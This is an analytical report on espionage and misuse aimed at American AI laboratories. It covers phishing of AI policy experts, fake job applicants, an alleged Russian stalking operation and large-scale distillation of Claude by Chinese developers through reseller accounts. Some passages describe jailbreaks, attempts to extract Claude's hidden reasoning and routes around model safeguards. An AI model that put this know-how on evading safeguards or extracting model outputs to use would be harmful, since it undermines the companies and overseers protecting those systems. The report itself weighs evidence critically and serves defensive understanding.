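Another possibility is that the chatbot account led to the culprit. It is not publicly known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI had the prompts on its own servers, and finding the culprit may have depended more on access to a customer's conversations than on analysis. The FBI could also have obtained the records from another provider, so we can't tell from the shared identifiers in the affidavit which company's chatbot it was.

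How much the models contributed depends on when they singled out Alfozan. If they did so before 5 October, OpenAI already had a suspect when it installed the camera, and the video confirmed what the models had detected. If they did so afterwards, the company already had video of him looking behind the television, and his wallet in a bag with a second recorder. OpenAI has not said which happened, so its claim cannot yet be checked, and it has a commercial interest in the more impressive version.

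Gioino asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions to the office agent had raised any alarm before staff found the recorder. The company had not replied when the article appeared.

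## False identities and pressure on staff

Alfozan worked at OpenAI under his own name. In some other attempts to reach AI companies through people, someone poses as a well-known expert and sends a friendly email, or applies for a job with an invented past. Others involve no disguise. Prosecutors say, for example, that one Russian followed an American company's employees around Palo Alto.

### Emails in other people's names

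In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security company Proofpoint describes a hacking group that it tracks as TA419 and calls "China-aligned". Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, writes that the group has been phishing (trying to trick people into giving up their logins) since at least April 2025. Its targets worked at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan. In 2026 it also targeted AI policy specialists.

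In February, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. In the subject line, the sender asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026). From 8 July, the suspected hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who used to work at the State Department. They invited experts to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or asked them to help with a Senate report on AI export controls.

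These opening messages were harmless, so a spam filter had little to catch. People who replied got a link to a fake login page for Microsoft's file storage. The page immediately passed whatever they typed to the real Microsoft service, so the password and one-time code worked as usual. The attackers kept the cookie that marks a browser as logged in, so they could read the account without logging in again. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, a type of login that works only at the genuine site's address. Some of the later messages carried malware instead of the link.

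Fewer than ten people, from several organisations, received the AI policy emails. Proofpoint took this as a sign that the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy rather than steal technology. The reported targets fit that reading, since they worked on regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, and none worked at a laboratory. Anthropic was involved only because the hackers used the name of one of its employees.

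The campaign could still matter to the laboratories. A policy expert's mailbox may contain frank messages from the laboratories' staff and their regulators. An impersonator could also imitate the real conversations in it, which would make the next fake email, perhaps to someone inside a laboratory, much harder to spot.

Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) describes a Proofpoint report that Chinese-speaking hackers had sent malware to fewer than ten people, all connected to one leading American AI organisation. In 2025, suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, in emails to people involved in trade talks, according to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025).

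### How firmly Proofpoint tied the group to China

Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. Each is fairly weak evidence alone, because hackers share and sell malware, anyone can rent a server, and many governments and companies would like to know what Washington plans to do about AI exports. The combination is more convincing, particularly as the group had spent over a year on defence, energy and foreign policy targets in the US and Japan, whereas a criminal after money would probably have picked richer victims.

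Proofpoint's confidence in the link to China is less clear. Neither Mascellino nor AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports a confidence level. Mascellino writes that Proofpoint thinks the campaigns "likely" feed Chinese intelligence gathering. That is a judgement about who benefits, and the hackers could be intelligence officers, contractors or freelancers who sell what they find. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations, but a general denial is weak evidence about this group.

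Headlines differed in how firmly they attributed the phishing. Jones's *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (2026) and Otto's *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (2026) stayed fairly close to Proofpoint's wording. Markovic's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) changed "China-aligned" to "Chinese spies", which implies that the attackers work for the Chinese state, something Proofpoint's term leaves open.

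Neither Mascellino nor AsiaOne also reports that anyone lost an account. Mascellino's statement that TA419 "walks away with the session cookies" describes what the fake page does when it works. One target, Alex Engler, spotted the fake, according to AsiaOne. Engler is a former White House official who now runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The other targets may have spotted it too, or may have noticed nothing. Proofpoint sells email security, so it is well placed to detect a suspicious message arriving, but Microsoft or the victim's employer would be better placed to detect a stranger using the account afterwards.

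The evidence for the campaign is therefore a company statement, and the public accounts do not establish that the hackers obtained anything.

### What Anthropic told investors

An impostor who gets hired is a worse problem than a hacked email account, because the company provides the laptop and the logins. Before its shares began trading in mid-November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that it had been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Constantin reports that the company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

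Companies make statements like these in the risk factors, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong for investors. US securities law lets shareholders sue over false statements in a filing and over omissions that make it misleading. An unnecessary warning does a company almost no harm, but a missing warning could become central to a lawsuit if the share price fell. Lawyers therefore include nearly every plausible risk and word the warnings broadly.

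In the version of the filing that became public in late October, Anthropic said its views on AI policy could expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions" by the US government. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reported the warning, which describes something that might happen and is not evidence that any official had planned it.

The statement about false identities deserves more weight because it is about the past and Anthropic could be liable if it were untrue, but it proves rather little. The quoted sentence contains no number and doesn't connect the applicants to any government. "Targeted" would cover an applicant who failed the first video interview as well as one who worked there for months.

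A fake applicant may only want the salary. North Korea has placed large numbers of remote IT workers in foreign companies under stolen identities, and US prosecutors say the scheme is mainly meant to earn money for the North Korean government. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, to eight and a half years in prison. A laboratory that rejected one of these applicants could truthfully say that a state had targeted it, even if the applicant had no interest in AI. Hiring one would still be a risk, because the worker would have access to the same files as any colleague and could later be told to copy them.

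The warning about pressure on staff is harder to interpret, because pressure might mean a threat to relatives abroad, an offer to pay off a debt, or a very generous job offer from a rival. The same warning covered both competitors and states, and according to Constantin, Anthropic said only that they *could* apply pressure.

The word "could" is some evidence that by autumn 2026 Anthropic knew of no serious case in which a state had pressured its staff. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over filings that presented security failures as a future risk when Google had already discovered one. Since then companies have had a strong reason to disclose when a risk they describe has already happened. The evidence is not strong, because a company does not have to tell investors about an incident too small to affect them, and an employee whose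 family is under threat has good reasons not to tell anyone.

### The Russian in Palo Alto

Prosecutors have alleged a state's involvement much more directly in the case of Igor D'iu. On 18 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that a grand jury had indicted D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an agent of Russia and stalking employees of a technology and defence company. The indictment describes the company, without naming it, as a large, publicly traded business whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Reporters have understood this to mean Palantir, which did not respond to a request for comment for *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026).

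Martin describes allegations that D'iu was recruited through Telegram, travelled from Russia to Mexico via Istanbul, and crossed into the US illegally. The operation allegedly included spying on employees electronically and compiling files on them and their relatives. D'iu also allegedly tailed one woman by road for nearly 30 miles, until she sought help at a police patrol car. The Justice Department released photographs that it says D'iu took of employees' laptop screens at tables outside two cafés a short walk from Palantir's offices. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that D'iu has been in federal custody since his first court appearance on 2 November.

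Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. His statement alone is weak evidence, because he had also said that Ding acted on behalf of China's government, which no court found.

To convict D'iu of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors must prove that he agreed to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, which neither Ding's charges nor Alfozan's required. A conviction on that charge would support the link to Russia with a court finding. For now the link is an allegation, and D'iu is presumed innocent. The other charges, of conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity document fraud, require proof of different things, and a conviction for stalking alone would not establish who sent him.

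The alleged motive is also unusual for a technology case. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) quotes the announcement as describing an operation "to target and harass employees" because the company had helped Ukraine. Photographs of laptop screens could reveal company information, but a dossier on someone's family is more useful for frightening or recruiting them. The published allegations do not make clear whether D'iu obtained anything of technical value.

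Palantir makes software for armed forces and other large customers, and is not a frontier AI laboratory. But a laboratory whose models help one side in a war could attract the same kind of attention, and its staff would be exposed in the same places. OpenAI has reportedly installed turnstiles and closed-off areas, but these do not protect an employee working at an outdoor café.

The Financial Times covered the Palantir case on 24 November in a long article on spying in Silicon Valley. Constantin's summary lists it with the OpenAI recorder and "the Nvidia affair" as events that have made state espionage a concern there. The list is a poor guide to the strength of each case, and the Nvidia affair needs separate evidence before anyone counts it as state spying.

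### A break-in that OpenAI kept private

Anthropic disclosed its fake applicants while it was selling shares to the public, which gave it a reason to disclose them. OpenAI had no such reason in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems. OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting, and the public learned of it about fifteen months later, when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

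The newspaper's two unnamed sources said the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. If they are right, the hacker got no model weights, though forum posts about training methods could still be valuable.

The executives decided not to announce the theft publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but the FBI might have been able to verify this.

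After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later said it disagreed with his description of its security. Neither the memo nor the reply is evidence of who the hacker was.

The best-known intrusion at a leading AI company might still be secret if two people had not talked to a reporter. There could be others like it, so a count of public cases may be too low. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. The rule did not apply to private companies such as OpenAI. It also let each company decide what was material, so even if it had applied, executives who considered a lone hacker's theft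 of some forum posts minor could have stayed silent.

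## What states obtain through the public service

The biggest reported efforts to copy American AI models were made through paid accounts rather than a break-in. Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of distilling the models by sending them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. Hackers and weapons researchers, some of whom probably work for governments, also use the public service for their work.

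### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer first writes a large set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training increases the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where p is the student's probability for each token. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar questions much as the teacher would.

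A few thousand answers are enough for a useful experiment. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

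The student's developer sees only the teacher's text, not its weights, and many different sets of weights could produce the same text. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and have a different design. It learns mainly what the examples cover, so it has to be fairly capable to begin with, and a company that distils still needs its own chips and training programme. Alibaba has said it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If 150 million distilled answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would come to less than 1% of that.

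The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning. The worked steps of a maths problem teach the student model a method it can use on other problems, whereas the answer alone teaches it only one result. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but many of the reported campaigns tried to get the full text anyway. Developers also use the teacher to write practice tasks and grade the student's attempts.

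The teacher's safeguards mostly do not carry over to the student. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer includes refusals in the training examples or separately trains it to refuse.

### From a company's complaint to a government accusation

American complaints about distillation go back to at least 2024. That year Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

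In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

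Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

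Anthropic's claims are specific and would embarrass the company if they were wrong. But Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders have to trust its reading of its own logs. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month, which makes the general picture more credible. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. A company can be based in China without acting for its government, but headlines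 such as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) did not make this distinction.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that the culprits were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. This went further than Kratsios, who had described the use of accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Neither method requires breaking into a network or gives anyone a copy of the model.

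The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Its cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the US government's most detailed accusation, a joint advisory on distillation. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency. The three agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

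China's foreign ministry rejected the US distillation advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

The agencies can combine reports from several American companies with their own intelligence, so their advisory deserves more weight than a complaint from one company. But part of its account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies listed twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Two of the twelve came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had also released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, though the agencies may have meant its later updates to those models.

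The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download under a licence that permits almost any use. Moonshot did not need a fake account to use it, and training on its answers would not normally count as theft.

Several companies support the main accusation, and these mistakes do not undermine it. But the mistakes suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much checking, and that nobody should rely on a particular entry without other evidence.

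The agencies' claim that distillation is "core" to the companies' strategy is also only an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company could make millions of queries because distillation is essential to its work, or because queries through a reseller are cheap and help a little.

### The 151 million exchanges

The largest number in the debate comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a second account of distillation published within two days of the advisory. It accuses seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all three months.

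| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

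The totals make Alibaba look more exceptional than it was, because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's traffic for only two weeks. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is more than a person would type in a day, but a single coding program can easily send several hundred requests.

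The figure counts exchanges, presumably a request and its answer, and not all of them became training examples. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* called them "151 million training queries", which is risky because one useful training example could take several exchanges. Anthropic says that Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days, and that most of them cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected.

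It is also not certain that all the exchanges were Alibaba's. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve many customers. Anthropic presumably tried to separate the companies' requests, but it did not explain how. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

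So the 151 million figure is a company statement about data that only Anthropic can see. The agencies' advisory does not independently confirm it. The advisory refers only to "millions" of exchanges, with no figure for Alibaba, and it may rest partly on the same logs, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies and Anthropic both named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

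The agencies and Anthropic also seem to disagree about Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. The agencies said Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable or the restricted Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu. Zhipu gave up on Fable because the model's cybersecurity safeguards interfered, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

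Anthropic has not seen any distillation attempts against Mythos, which the general public cannot use. Anthropic's other defences have had mixed results. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, a developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked.

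The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the distillers learn less from them. This could work better than a ban because the distiller might not notice. However, innocent customers whose traffic looked suspicious would also get worse answers, which is a real problem when a reseller mixes their traffic with distillers' traffic in the same accounts.

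### Is it theft?

Distillation is legal in itself, and American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime. News reports sometimes miss this distinction. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three developers of breaking "corporate law", although the Anthropic statement it quoted referred only to the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

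The way developers get access could be criminal. Anthropic alleges that resellers open accounts with stolen payment cards and use access keys stolen from other customers, which would be fraud however the buyer uses the answers. It is less clear how much the AI developers know about this. MiniMax would have the weakest claim to ignorance, because Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it.

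American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to three people familiar with the talks. According to one unnamed American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne also cites this official on how much distillation has helped China.

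### How much of China's progress it explains

According to the same official, the US government believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources are anonymous, and each side has a reason to prefer its own answer, because if copying explains the progress, American chip restrictions look more effective and Chinese engineers look less able.

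Anthropic, which supports those restrictions, takes a position close to Washington's. In February it said Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its September report adds that in the company's own research, distillation produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. The campaigns could therefore have helped a lot, but measuring how much they did help would require comparing, say, Alibaba's latest Qwen model with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could do.

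The size of the gap also does not show how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Distillation would keep their models a few months behind, because a developer cannot copy a model before its release, but a company that reads the leaders' papers, hires good engineers and works hard would also be a few months behind. A better test is whether Chinese progress slows noticeably when American laboratories cut off access, as it should if Washington is right. If the gap stays the same, distillation is probably only one factor, unless the developers have found another way to get access.

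People who worry about distillation also think it has limits. Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### State direction or commercial copying

None of this shows that the Chinese government organised the copying. The agencies said only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". An official could have become aware of it just by reading the technical literature, because Chinese researchers openly describe distilling American models. Reuters found the practice in a review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents.

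Better evidence would be an instruction to a company to distil an American model, money set aside for that purpose, or a requirement to hand the results to a ministry or the armed forces. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation to make AI cheaper, especially for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. This is industrial policy, and it would make sense even if companies distilled only Chinese models. CyberScoop's report on the advisory called distillation a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", but the agencies were describing the companies' own strategies.

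The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. It also found a deliberate, state-funded Chinese strategy to spread freely downloadable models around the world. The report has annexes on state support for AI developers and on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as well as a classified annex. State funding gives a government influence over a company, but does not by itself show that officials plan the company's training runs. People do not usually draw that conclusion about American laboratories, which also take government money and contracts.

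Much of what the companies allegedly did looks commercial. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its models partly to collect conversations from foreign programmers, which it then replayed through Claude. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

This rerouting is also some of the best evidence against close state control, because it sent Chinese secrets to an American company. A Moonshot customer that Anthropic thinks is probably connected to the PLA uploaded surveillance records about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a police case-management system, and others that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A Chinese security service supervising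 the campaigns is unlikely to have allowed this. Officials may still have encouraged the copying in general without asking how the companies did it.

The link to the state is clearer when state employees do the distilling. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems for defence work (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). This evidence is unusually easy to check because the researchers described the work themselves. It shows that parts of the Chinese state benefit from American models, but not that the state directed Alibaba or Moonshot.

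### Hackers and weapons researchers as customers

A state can also use the model without distilling it. This gives the state less than distillation does, because the help stops when the company closes the account, although the state keeps whatever the model has already produced.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to carry out much of a spying campaign. They tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies (Fortune, 2025). The targets also included banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers breached a small number of the targets (Qasim, 2025, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*,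 2025).

The September 2026 report describes six groups or individuals who used Claude for work related to conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The evidence that they worked for a state varies a lot:

- The strongest Chinese case concerns software for planning attacks on air defences, with Taiwan as the default scenario. Account data and flagged content linked the user to research institutions that included the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.
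- A second Chinese user drafted a proposal for a naval weapons system. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a defence manufacturer but said that it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.
- A third gathered public information about American directed-energy weapons for briefings to senior Chinese officials. Anthropic inferred "state-grade tradecraft" from the breadth and sophistication of the work.
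- In one Russian case, Anthropic concluded that the users were probably freelancers and not a state body. They claimed to have government funding, which it could not verify.
- The other Russian user described himself or herself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Some of the orders cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers.
- Anthropic placed the last group in northern Yemen and did not name a government behind it.

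The reasoning in the directed-energy case is questionable. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, because AI lets one person do what once took a skilled team. The same should apply to intelligence reports, since a user with Claude's help can produce a long, well-organised briefing without state training. The stated readership is better evidence, provided the user told Claude the truth.

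Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of biology-related activity by institutions connected to hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A state institution's use of an American model is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme.

Bans do not always last. After Anthropic shut down one platform that gave life scientists in restricted countries access to Claude, the platform's operator returned within days.

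### What outsiders can check

Security researchers criticised the November 2025 report for its lack of technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and malicious files that help other defenders recognise the same intruder. Security firms normally publish these when they accuse a state of hacking. Without them, organisations that Anthropic did not contact could not check whether the group had attacked them too, and independent experts could not compare the group with others they already knew.

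Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This protects possible victims but does little to help readers judge whether the attribution to China is sound.

The September 2026 report is better in this respect, at least for hacking. It includes indicators for a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Anthropic names the group's malware and describes more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had separately reported in July on the same method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can compare the two accounts, which makes this the best-supported state hacking case in Anthropic's reports.

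The distillation chapter has no such list, although the report gives internet addresses and domain names for a network of fake dating apps. Secrecy is reasonable here, because Alibaba would change the patterns Anthropic used to identify it if they were published, and many of the addresses belong to resellers with other customers. But Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine the logs and confirm the count of 151 million without revealing how it detects distillation. In February it said that unnamed industry partners had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own platforms. If those partners published figures for the same accounts, outsiders would no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

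## Claims that spies are already inside

A state learns very little about what happens inside an AI company by paying to use its models. Having someone on the staff helps, and some people think China already does. The boldest public claim comes from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. A month later the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic.

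### Coxon's estimate

Coxon seems to have given the 90% figure on the PBD Podcast, an American interview show. Mathrubhumi, a newspaper that paraphrases him in Malayalam, adds that he thinks China can hack American AI companies and steal their technology. Few people would dispute that China could do this, but that doesn't show it has. The newspaper's summary mentions no suspect, incident or document behind the figure, so it is a personal estimate.

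He is better placed than most people to guess. According to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He would have seen how carefully colleagues at both companies handled files. But a pretraining researcher does not normally see FBI warnings to the company or the work of its internal investigators, and a competent spy would have looked to him like any other colleague.

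His exact meaning matters too. A spy at one or more of the two companies is more likely than spies at both. "Spy" could also cover a trained intelligence officer, an engineer under pressure, or someone who once answered an official's questions on a trip home, and 90% would be unremarkable if the definition were broad enough.

### How few spies it takes

Even if each employee is very unlikely to be a spy, there can be a high chance that at least one is. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Suppose it and OpenAI have a round 10,000 between them, and each employee independently has a chance p of working for Chinese intelligence. The chance of at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, which reaches 90% when p is about 1 in 4,300. Coxon could therefore hold his view while believing that more than 99.9% of his former colleagues were not spies.

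The answer depends heavily on p. The last column of the table gives the chance that a hypothetical group of 500 people with access to the model weights includes at least one spy.

| Chance per employee | Expected spies among 10,000 | At least one among 10,000 | At least one among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 4,300 | 2.3 | 90% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 5% |
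| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.05% |

Nobody has measured p, and I doubt that anyone could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 by working in an office.

Someone who finds those two rates equally plausible should put the chance of at least one spy at about 55%. To be 90% sure, Coxon has to be fairly confident that the true rate is not near the bottom of the table. If he meant that each company has a spy, his claim requires a rate of about 1 in 1,700, or roughly six spies in total.

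The calculation also assumes that spies appear independently of one another, though one recruit may bring in others. For the same average number of spies, such clustering makes it more likely that a company has none. But an intelligence service would target the people with the best access, so the figures for the group of 500 may be too low.

### What the published evidence measures

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies on AI, has made the broadest claims about theft from the laboratories. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, investigated the laboratories in coordination with the State Department. According to The Washington Times (2024), they spoke to insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, but would not say which company had which problem because they wanted to protect their sources.

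Some of the accounts they heard are concrete, such as staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work and some people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. These accounts concern how easy a theft would be. Edouard Harris went much further, telling the newspaper that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but he did not name a stolen model, a thief or a date. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might use.

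In one of Gladstone's anecdotes, a security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. The brothers rightly found this reasoning poor, since a state that had stolen a model would have good reasons to hide it. But the lack of a matching Chinese model is not evidence of theft either. The story is also third-hand, having passed from the official to an AI worker, then through an insider to Gladstone.

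Gladstone's 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, has the same limits. It cites a former OpenAI researcher who described two security weaknesses, one of which allegedly went unaddressed for months after staff raised it on an internal channel. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated. Even if the researcher was right, the existence of these weaknesses is not evidence that anyone exploited them.

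The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, investigated Chinese intelligence gathering at Stanford University in May 2025. Its main case was a man calling himself Charles Chen, who posed as a Stanford student and contacted a woman there who researched China. He encouraged her to visit Beijing and to move their conversation to a Chinese messaging app. The newspaper also interviewed academics, students and outside experts, many of them anonymously, and concluded that Chinese spies were working on campus. The laboratories hire many people trained at Stanford, so an intelligence service that cultivated students there might later have contacts inside a laboratory. The investigation did not trace anyone from Stanford into a laboratory, and information is much easier to gather at a university, where people share most of their work.

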